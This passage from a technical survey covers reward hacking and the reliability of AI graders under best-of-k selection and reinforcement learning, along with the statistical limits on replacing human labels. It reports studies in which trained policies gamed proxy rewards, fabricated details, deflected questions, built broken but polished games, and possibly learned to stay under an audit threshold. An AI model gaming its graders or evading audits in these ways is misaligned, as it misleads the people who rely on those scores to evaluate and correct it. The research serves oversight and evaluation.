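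An audit done before selection could miss the problem. A random sample of 200 unselected answers has a 13% chance of containing no flawed answers, and the correlation would then appear to be 0.89.

Hand-written reward functions in reinforcement learning often over-reward rare behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, observe that most catalogued cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous, and that correcting a few transitions between states may be enough to restore good behaviour. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, so they provide little evidence about how often language-model graders have such flaws.

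### A correlation that holds only under the original policy

The grader with the rare flaw has a 0.83 correlation with people's judgments before selection, but selecting by its score makes the policy worse at every k above 1. This fits the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). The paper calls a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. The correlation need not hold anywhere else. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

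In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier, much stricter definition. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value could never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. Almost no practical grader could meet this definition, whereas most useful graders are correlated proxies for some base policy.

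Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximize average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely and the others wait indefinitely. In all five environments they tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after unrestrained optimization.

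Their main theorem limits the damage in terms of how far the new policy has moved. Let ρ₀ be the correlation under the base policy, and let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the human scores and grades under that policy. For a policy that produces only outputs the base policy could also produce,

(gain in human score)/σ_Y ≥ (1/ρ₀) × [(gain in grade)/σ_F − √((1 − ρ₀²)χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. The penalty for moving away from the base policy is smaller when the original correlation is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing this divergence during training instead of using the usual KL penalty.

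*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that χ² is at most (k − 1)²/(2k − 1) for best-of-k selection. We can use this value to check the theorem against the independent-error model, where ρ₀ is 0.71. At k = 4, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.32 in the average human score, and the true gain is 0.73. The guaranteed gain stays positive up to k = 12. At k = 16, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.20, although the human score actually rises by 1.25. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of k, much faster than the average grade. For the grader that rewards a rare flaw, the bound is negative at every k above 1, so it never guarantees an improvement that does not occur.

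The theorem is about the average human score and does not limit the correlation ρ under the new policy, which determines the savings. The average score and the correlation can move in opposite directions. With independent errors, 256 draws raise the average human score by two standard deviations while ρ falls from 0.71 to 0.36. With the rare flaw, 1,024 draws lower the average human score by about two points while ρ rises from 0.83 to 0.89. A team therefore cannot tell from the absence of reward hacking whether its grader still saves labels, or from a high correlation whether its policy has improved.

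### Grader errors with heavy tails

In both constructed cases, very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, so a few enormous errors can dominate the top grades. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, with a policy that optimizes a grade F = Y + E, where the error E has heavy tails.

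One of their results covers keeping only answers whose grade exceeds a threshold, which is close to best-of-k selection. If the grader's error E is independent of the human score Y and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average human score of the selected answers returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because the highest grades come almost entirely from error. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and human scores have no upper limit, the average human score of the selected answers grows without bound.

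They also prove that a KL penalty does not always prevent the bad outcome. When grades are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average grade by making outputs with extremely high grades slightly more common, while its KL divergence from the original policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

In the human audit, the selected answers vary in quality about as much as unselected ones, but their grades vary mostly because of error, so ρ approaches zero and the tuned estimate approaches the human-only one. If Y and E each started with a variance of 1, the variance of the tuned estimate would rise from at most 0.5/n to about 1/n. With normal errors, selection left that variance unchanged.

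The plain estimate degrades much more. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, the variance of the largest of k errors grows roughly as k^(2/3). Going from 16 draws to 256 would multiply that variance by about six. The estimate does not recover later, as it does with the rare flaw, because the largest errors never settle into a constant offset.

Pass/fail grades and scores out of 10 cannot have heavy tails, because they are bounded. Heavy tails are a concern for reward models, and Mroueh notes that most of these produce scores with no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model, its scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify, and a search for adversarial inputs found none with rewards high enough to cause the predicted failure.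 The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it does not rule out such failures.

A team can run a similar check without human labels. Mroueh proves that if the original grades have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, best-of-k selection can raise the average grade by at most

σ√(2(log k − (k − 1)/k))

For the independent-error model at k = 16, this ceiling is 2.71 and the actual rise is 2.50. A rise well above the ceiling would suggest heavier tails. The expression in the inner brackets is the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-k selection. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off well below the formula's value, so the ceiling may be too high, and a rise below it is only weak evidence against heavier tails.

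Light tails are not enough to make optimization safe, because the reassuring results also require the errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which human scores are standard normal and the grader makes normally distributed errors only on answers that people score between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest grades all go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though open reward models appear to have light tails. The rare flaw is a simple case of the same problem, because the grader most overestimates the answers that people like least.

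## Reinforcement learning against a grader: where agreement fell and where it held

Unlike best-of-k selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and over hundreds of updates it can make outputs common that the original policy almost never produced. Theory gives little guidance on how this affects ρ, so the evidence must come from training runs. Most researchers studying these runs track average scores, and a few count how often the grader agrees with a trusted label. They rarely report correlations, although the savings depend on them.

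### Gold models in place of people

Human verdicts are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the gain in the average gold score:

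best-of-k: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast exploitation of the proxy erodes the gain. The best-of-k curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-k formula using data up to k = 1,000 and tested it successfully at k = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, so the curves do not predict even the average gap between grade and gold score.

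Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-k for the same improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. These results are for average scores.

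Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. Suppose the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K from the original in KL divergence. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, they prove that

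gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K in this bound limits how far any policy can improve while staying close to the original, even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. The M limits how much anyone can learn from the comparisons, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Moving the policy further than about log(pM) from the original therefore brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats (the natural-log unit) of KL divergence.

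Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fit with an R² between 97% and 99%. They optimized by best-of-k and by directly reweighting the policy's responses, not by reinforcement learning, and they too measured the average gold score. A team can use the law to help decide when to stop optimizing, but not to determine how well the grades still track human verdicts on the final policy.

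### Rising grades and a level gold score

In a more detailed study, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) follow reinforcement learning runs over 600 steps. They borrow the economic term "rent" for the part of a response's proxy score that its gold score does not support, calculated as the proxy score minus the gold score once both are on a common scale. With the gold score in place of the human verdict, rent is F − Y, the negative of the quantity the rectifier averages.

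The policies and the two proxy reward models came from two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers matched the proxies so that each picked the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models whose scores correlated at 0.925. Two language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score on about 85% and 86% of pairs, but no people rated the responses.

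For each run, Wang and colleagues calculated the unbacked share of the gain:

unbacked share = 1 − (rise in gold score)/(rise in proxy score)

They also asked each policy about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws and novels, and posed 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Unbacked share of gain | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
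|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | none yet | | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy could check facts, and each rewarded a different substitute for accuracy. Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above honest admissions of uncertainty, and the policies trained on it learned to fabricate almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, so the policies trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

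Across the main runs, the average gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while the proxy score kept rising. The unbacked share in that run grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in the gold score to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift.

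An average can stay level while particular kinds of answers get much worse. The Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy answered 35% of the factual questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards. A team running a question-answering system would certainly notice this drop, but one measuring approval on general prompts might not.

One bias in the study did behave like an offset. Proxies gave responses from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations more rent than proxies from other families did. This difference was present before any optimization and barely changed between k = 1 and k = 256 in best-of-k selection. To the extent that it applies evenly to a policy's outputs, the rectifier removes it without reducing precision.

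### Audits inside the training loop

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional checks by the gold models could restrain the policy. When they audited a response, they used the gold score as the training reward instead of the proxy score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit rate and the penalty size together, keeping their product constant across the random-audit conditions below.

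The gold score was now part of the reward, so it was no longer a neutral measure of quality. The researchers therefore had the two outside judges compare each final policy's responses with the original policy's.

| Audits during training | Responses audited | Judges prefer the trained policy | Unbacked share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, very large fine | 2% | 67.2% | 20% |
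| Random, large fine | 5% | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random, small fine | 20% | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted, large fine | 8.2% | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. The rare audits halved the unbacked share but hardly improved the responses, so a smaller average gap does not prove that the policy is better. One likely reason is that a few heavily penalized responses dominated the training updates.

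The targeted audits checked a response whenever the main proxy scored it well above the other family's proxy. They produced the best policy of any partial audit but used more audits than planned, because the two proxies disagreed more often as the policy changed. Per audit, random and targeted checks raised the judges' preference by about the same amount. Slightly more responses than expected (3.7%) fell just under the targeting threshold, a first sign that the policy had learned to stay below it, but the difference from the random-audit run was not statistically clear.

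These audits are for training, and a team cannot reuse their targeting rule to measure approval. The rule never selects responses below the threshold, so the rectifier would describe only the responses on which the proxies disagree, and reweighting could not supply the missing ones. The human audit still has to be a random sample. If a team uses its human verdicts in training, as Wang and colleagues did with the gold scores, it also needs fresh verdicts to evaluate the result.

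### From an average gap to the rectifier's variance

The precision of the plain estimate depends on how much Y − F varies. The unbacked share of 41% describes the average of Y − F, so it does not translate into a loss of precision.

In the Qwen run with the Qwen proxy, the gold score rose by about 1.2 standard deviations and the proxy score by about 2.0, which opened an average gap of 0.8. Suppose the unearned 0.8 came from a fraction s of responses, each overrated by 0.8/s, and that overrating had nothing to do with a response's quality or the proxy's other errors. It would then add

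s(1 − s) × (0.8/s)² = 0.64 × (1 − s)/s

to the variance of the grades and to the variance of Y − F. Wang and colleagues report that before reinforcement learning the proxies correlated with the gold score at about 0.71. Starting from there, with both scores having a variance of 1, the same average gap is compatible with very different savings.

| Share of responses overrated | Overrating of each | Variance of Y − F | Correlation ρ | Efficiency factor, plain estimate | Efficiency factor, tuned estimate |
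|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.16 |

The published averages cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Exploitation can make the grader's errors more uniform. Before training, fabricated answers had about 1.5 standard deviations more rent than honest ones under the Qwen proxy. The Qwen policy fabricated in 83% of the probes before training and 97% afterwards. If that difference in rent stayed the same, the variance that fabrication adds to Y − F on such questions would have fallen by about four fifths, because nearly every answer now has the same flaw. The Qwen policy trained on the Llama proxy went from deflecting 10% of factual questions to deflecting 67%. Its answers therefore became more mixed, and a grader that overrates deflection would make more uneven errors on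 them.

Average curves do contain one clue about the correlation. Suppose a small update multiplies the probability of each response by 1 plus η times the amount by which its grade exceeds the average grade for that prompt. The average human score then changes by η times the covariance of Y and F among responses to the same prompt, and the average grade changes by η times the variance of F. Dividing one by the other gives

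change in average human score / change in average grade = within-prompt covariance / within-prompt variance of F

The right-hand side is the best weight λ* for a very large pool, calculated within prompts. If the gold score levels off while the proxy score is still rising, the proxy has probably stopped separating better from worse responses to the same prompt. If the gold score falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy probably gives the worse responses higher scores.

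This is only a rough guide. Real updates change many responses at once, and the KL penalty counteracts the push toward higher grades. The ratio also leaves out differences between prompts, which accounted for most of the variance in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data. Those differences could keep the overall ρ, and therefore the savings, well above zero long after the gold score stops rising.

Wang and colleagues could settle the question for their own runs. Every ten steps, they scored the policy's answers to 500 prompts with both the proxy and the gold models. They could calculate the correlation at each checkpoint from these scores, but they report it only once, before training. None of the reinforcement learning studies discussed here reports the correlation between grades and human verdicts at successive checkpoints.

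### Factual answers that became easier to grade

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from a run in which agreement improved. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions from memory, briefly and directly. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked each response right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. It supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the researchers needed to check that the trained models had not simply learned to exploit its mistakes.

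They collected human labels for 200 responses, half from before training and half from after. The agreement rate rose from 89% to 95%. We can also calculate the correlation and the savings from their published counts, using the same steps as for the constructed pass/fail grader.

| Out of 100 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts, judge accepts | 45 | 59 |
| Human accepts, judge rejects | 11 | 5 |
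| Human rejects, judge accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Human rejects, judge rejects | 44 | 36 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Efficiency factor, tuned estimate | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Here, correlation rose with agreement and the savings nearly doubled, the reverse of what happened with the constructed grader. Yang's judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, and after training it wrongly rejected fewer good answers.

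The samples are too small to establish that agreement rose, since the six-point increase has a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 13.5 points. The absence of false acceptances is not conclusive either. People rejected only 36 of the responses sampled after training, so the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 8%. The sample also mixes two model families and two sets of questions, so 0.80 and 0.90 are not correlations for any single policy. Still, a collapse like the one in the constructed example, where the grader came to pass 95% of bad answers, would have been obvious.

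Yang and colleagues tested five other judges on the same responses. Agreement with people rose for three of them, stayed at 91% for GPT-5 and fell from 85% to 83% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the judge used in training, agreement rose by six points, the same as for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used in training. This suggests that the policies learned to give clearer answers in general rather than answers suited to one judge. The judge had the reference answer and only a short answer to check, so the policies could gain little from style or apparent diligence.

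### A judge that stayed calibrated

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems using a judge that never saw the answer key. The judge, built by their company FuturixAI on a 27-billion-parameter model, returned the probability that a solution's final answer was correct. They calibrated those probabilities once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and left the judge unchanged after that.

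Each of the 25,600 solutions the policy produced over 100 training steps received both a probability from the judge and a verdict from the answer key. The policy's accuracy on a standard test, MATH500, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly what training on the answer key achieved. The judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that grades were inflating.

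If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of being correct are correct. Calibration alone does not reduce the number of human verdicts needed. If a policy is right 70% of the time, a judge that returns 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for evaluation.

The Brier score is more informative. It is the average of (F − Y)², which equals the variance of Y − F plus the square of the average gap. The judge's Brier score over the run was 0.077 and its average gap was about 0.05, so the variance of Y − F was about 0.075. If the policy was right on 70% of the training problems, close to its accuracy on the test, the variance of Y was 0.21 and the plain estimate had an efficiency factor of about 2.8. A second judge, based on the same model but without the specialized training, had a Brier score of 0.106 and a larger gap, which gives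 a factor of about 2.2 by the same calculation.

These figures pool all 100 steps, so they show that the judge was useful over the whole run, but not that its correlation stayed steady. The run was also short. Its 100 steps produced the same number of responses as Wang and colleagues had generated by step 50, when the unbacked share in their example run was still only 7%. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one random seed per run and tested their own company's judge, so an independent replication with longer training would be valuable.

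The judge was less reliable on hard problems. When training used only problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. At a cut-off of 0.5, it passed 65% of the correct solutions and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. These pass/fail grades would have a correlation of about 0.53 with the answer key, for an efficiency factor of about 1.4. Using the judge's probabilities directly might improve both figures.

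The share of wrong solutions that the grader passed did not rise over that run, so the low savings seem to reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than the policy exploiting the grader. A team that switches to harder test questions could see the same drop in savings without any further training.

### A reward twice as generous as its raters

The two preceding studies graded answers that are either right or wrong. *CogEvol* (2026) covers a less clear-cut task, generating slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Its developers built the reward from vision-language judges' scores and automatic tests that operate a page's controls. They checked it against human ratings of 128 pages from two models of different sizes.

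On scales from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, so a team reporting the raw reward would have greatly overstated the average human rating. The reward still correlated fairly well with the human ratings, so it could reduce the number of human labels needed once a rectifier had corrected its average.

| Version of the reward | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Efficiency factor, tuned estimate |
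|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only, earlier prompts | 0.609 | 0.672 | 1.59 |
| Judges only, revised prompts | 0.715 | 0.741 | 2.05 |
| Judges plus automatic tests, revised prompts | 0.675 | 0.749 | 1.84 |

With the earlier prompts, scores had clustered at the top of the scale. The judge gave one model's pages full marks for scientific correctness 91% of the time. The revised prompts described what each score meant, which spread the scores out and brought them closer to the human ratings.

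Adding the automatic tests raised the rank correlation but lowered the Pearson correlation. The tests gave zero to 18 pages that did not respond to the user, while people gave 13 of them some credit for their static content. A firm zero makes sense in training because it does not reward the policy for attractive pages that do not work. It makes evaluation somewhat less precise, however, because the savings depend on the Pearson correlation. Putting the rank correlation of 0.749 into the formula would give an efficiency factor of 2.3 instead of 1.84. A team could train on the stricter score and use the judges' score in its estimate.

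The comparison is limited as evidence about optimization because the developers did not measure the correlation before and after reinforcement learning. It also pools pages from a weak model and a strong one, and the difference between the models probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for either alone.

The developers did describe one clear case of exploitation. An earlier version of the reward scored pages mainly from screenshots, and a model trained on it produced educational games that looked good but did not work. When the developers rescored that model with the automatic tests included, its games averaged 18.8 out of 100, down from 54.6 before this stage of training. Under the old scoring, the drop was less than ten points. On other kinds of page, the model had improved as much as one trained on the stricter reward.

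This is uneven inflation confined to a recognizable group of outputs. If a team had used the old reward as its grader, correcting games separately from other pages would have removed the difference in average error between the two groups, but it would not have made the reward better at distinguishing playable games from broken ones.

### What separates the runs

| Study | What served as truth | KL penalty coefficient | What the study measured |
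|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | 0 in most runs | Average scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Two gold reward models | 0.005 | Average scores; correlation before training |
| Yang and colleagues | Human labels | 0.001 | Agreement before and after training |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Answer key | 0.001 | Calibration and Brier score during training |
| *CogEvol* | Human ratings | 0.001 | Correlation, pooled over two models |

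A strong penalty on drift does not explain why agreement held for some graders, since the two runs with the most reassuring results used a smaller coefficient than Wang and colleagues did. The coefficients are not strictly comparable because the rewards had different scales, but the penalty matters within a single set-up. When Wang and colleagues lowered their coefficient to 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05.

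Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty can therefore limit how much a policy exploits the grader's errors, but it does not correct them.

A better explanation is that responses in the factual and mathematical runs were either right or wrong, and the grader's task was to detect which. In Wang's runs, the proxies scored general helpfulness, and formatting, length and confident detail could influence their scores. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain in the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy. However, longer answers don't prove that a policy is exploiting its grader. The average solution from Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy grew from 837 tokens to 1,056, and solutions from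 the policy trained on the answer key grew by almost the same amount.

An error that the grader neither rewards nor penalizes reduces the savings from the start, but optimization need not make it worse. Wang and colleagues' proxies gave responses about the same score whether or not they followed a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold models scored those that did much lower. Training did not make the policies noticeably more likely to follow such suggestions.

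The broken games are a partial exception, because the screenshot-based reward did not reward broken controls themselves. It did reward visual polish, and the policy probably gained more from adding polish than from writing working code. Optimization may spare a quality the grader overlooks only while that quality does not compete with something the grader rewards.

The same weakness in a grader can also have opposite effects on different policies. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models against a language model that simulated user satisfaction. Half of the simulated users were happy to receive harmful or one-sided answers. In a therapy setting, larger models learned less harmful behaviour towards those users than smaller ones did, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The correlation was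 +0.81 in general advice and +0.72 in political questions, where larger models tended to be more harmful. These correlations are based on average harm scores from a separate judge, so they do not measure the savings. But they suggest that an audit of one policy may not reveal how another will exploit the same grader.

The graders whose agreement held were also much more capable than the policies they graded. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 27-billion-parameter judge for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and Yang's human check covered policies about a tenth the size of the judge. Wang's proxies were similar in size to the policies trained against them. Training these proxies on more comparisons made them harder to exploit, even at the same size. In best-of-64 selection, the unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

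## A grader less accurate than the model it grades

A team that has just trained the strongest model available has no more capable model to use as a grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no better at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction of the grader's pass/fail grades can save more than half of the human labels. This limit holds even with unlimited grades and a model that nobody has optimized against the grader.

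### Why no other correction does better

Their model uses the same three quantities as the constructed pass/fail example: the human approval rate b, the grader's sensitivity p and its specificity q. For each audited output, the team sees which of the four combinations of human verdict and grade occurred. An output with only a grade is less informative, because the grader's pass rate g depends on b, p and q together. The team wants to estimate b, but p and q are also unknown because both can change from one policy to the next.

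The proof starts from the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the probability of the data changes as each unknown changes. Information from independent observations adds up:

total information = n × (information in one audited output) + N × (information in one grade)

The Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard theorem in statistics, implies that no unbiased estimate of b can have a variance below the entry for b in the inverse of the matrix. Dorner and colleagues computed that entry with algebra software, and it equals the variance of the tuned estimate at its best weight. So no other unbiased formula can improve on the tuned estimate's efficiency factor, which is 1/(1 − ρ²) with a very large pool of grades. This minimum variance applies at any sample size, whereas Chen and colleagues' optimality result concerns large samples. The tuned estimate reaches the minimum exactly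 only if the team knows the best weight in advance.

The theorem applies only when verdicts and grades are pass/fail and b, p and q are strictly between 0 and 1. The estimate must be unbiased and may use only the verdicts and grades, not the content of the prompts. A January 2026 revision made explicit that the outputs must also be independent draws from one distribution and that the sampling must be non-adaptive. The theorem therefore does not cover a team that looks at the grades before deciding which outputs to audit.

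### Where the factor of two comes from

By the main theorem, if the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the efficiency factor is at most 2.

Comparing the agreement rate with b formalizes the idea that the grader is no better at the task than the policy. On yes/no questions, the agreement rate is the share of questions the grader would answer correctly itself. With more than two options, the agreement rate can exceed the grader's accuracy, because a grader that picks the wrong answer can still correctly reject a different wrong answer. The limit may therefore not apply to a grader slightly less accurate than the policy on multiple-choice questions, so a team should check the agreement rate rather than the grader's accuracy.

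Suppose people approve 900 of a model's 1,000 outputs, and the grader misjudges 100 of the 1,000. The model's approval rate and the grader's accuracy are both 90%, and the savings depend on which outputs the grader misjudges.

| Good outputs failed | Bad outputs passed | Correlation ρ | Efficiency factor, tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
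| 0 | 100 | undefined | 1.00 |

In the best case, the grader catches all 100 bad outputs but also fails 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. In the worst case, it passes everything. Dorner and colleagues check all the possibilities this way in their proof. For any given approval and agreement rates, ρ² is highest when q is 0 or 1. It cannot exceed 1/9 at q = 0, and it approaches 1/2 at q = 1 only as the approval and agreement rates both approach 100%.

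Their argument for graders that return a score between 0 and 1 is shorter and also gives a tighter limit. Take a calibrated score F, and define the soft agreement as the average of YF + (1 − Y)(1 − F), which is the average probability that the grader gave to the verdict people actually reached. For a calibrated score, the average squared error is the average of F(1 − F), and one minus the soft agreement is exactly twice that. So

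1 − ρ² = (average squared error)/(b(1 − b)) = (1 − soft agreement)/(2b(1 − b))

If the soft agreement is no higher than b, the numerator is at least 1 − b, so 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2b) and the efficiency factor is at most 2b. This limit is 1.4 for a policy with 70% approval and 1.8, the value in the first row of the table, for one with 90%.

Recalibrating a score never lowers ρ², so the limit also covers uncalibrated scores if their soft agreement after recalibration is at most b. Pass/fail graders that meet the main theorem's condition also meet this one. The result for continuous scores is weaker in that it limits only the prediction-powered estimate, not every unbiased method.

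The limit rises gradually as the grader improves. If the grader makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the policy, with ε no greater than 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. A grader with half the policy's error rate could therefore save up to three quarters of the labels. For a pass/fail grader that agrees with people at least as often as they approve the outputs, the same algebra gives a limit that a team can calculate from its audit:

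efficiency factor ≤ 2b(1 − b)/(disagreement rate)

### What an agreement rate leaves open

The rate at which a grader agrees with people limits how large the savings can be, but even a high rate doesn't guarantee any savings. Suppose people approve 95% of outputs, and a grader passes a random 95% without looking at them. The two agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of outputs, and the average grade is exactly right, but the correlation between their verdicts is zero. Dorner and colleagues show that such a case exists for every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. The team can't benefit from the grader being unbiased because it doesn't know that the grader is unbiased, and checking would take as many human verdicts as estimating b directly.

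A high agreement rate doesn't rule out serious bias either. The paper quotes an agreement rate of 85% between judges and experts on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. At that rate, raw grades could overstate one model's approval by 15 percentage points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, only differences above 30 points would reliably show which model is better. Ranking models that differ by two points or less would require an agreement rate of at least 99% for every model.

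Rankings can even reverse when a weaker grader judges stronger models. For example, if a grader is right on 80% of yes/no questions, and two models are right on all of those and some others, each additional correct answer contradicts the grader and counts as a mistake. A model with 85% accuracy would score 95%, and one with 95% accuracy would score 85%.

In this situation the grader passes every wrong answer the better model gives, and the efficiency factor cannot exceed 1.125. For the model with 95% accuracy it would be only 1.01, using a small negative weight. The plain estimate, which gives the grades full weight, would have a factor of 0.25, so a team that used it would waste three quarters of its audit even though nobody had optimized the model against the grader.

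Youden's J is more informative than the agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the average of p and q, and prove that

4b(1 − b)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ |J|

In their experiments, the savings were usually much closer to the lower end of this range. If J is positive, ρ² also cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. A grader that catches only 5% of bad outputs therefore has an efficiency factor of at most 1.05, however often it agrees with people.

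### Savings on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The judge answered each question itself and passed the policy's answer if the two matched. The researchers also used MT-Bench, a set of mostly open-ended questions without reference answers, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Experts voted on which of two responses was better, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the truth and dropped ties. They ran a smaller experiment on TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark. They used each measured correlation to calculate the efficiency factor with unlimited grades.

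| Benchmark | Judge | Policy | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Five models from Llama 3 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Below 2 |
| MMLU | Strongest judges | Llama 2 7B | Above 2 |
| MMLU, using the judge's probabilities | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Below 2 |
| MMLU, using the judge's probabilities | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3 70B | Slightly above 2 |
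| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Six models from Llama 13B to GPT-4 | Below 2, sometimes close |
| TruthfulQA | Palmyra-X | Llama 2 7B | Below 2 |

The factor stayed below 2 in several cases where the theorem allowed a higher value, such as GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MMLU it was often far below 2. Using the probability the judge gave to the policy's answer, instead of the judge's chosen answer, raised the savings in every case. These models are now old, so the results may not carry over to current judges, but the theorem doesn't depend on how old the models are.

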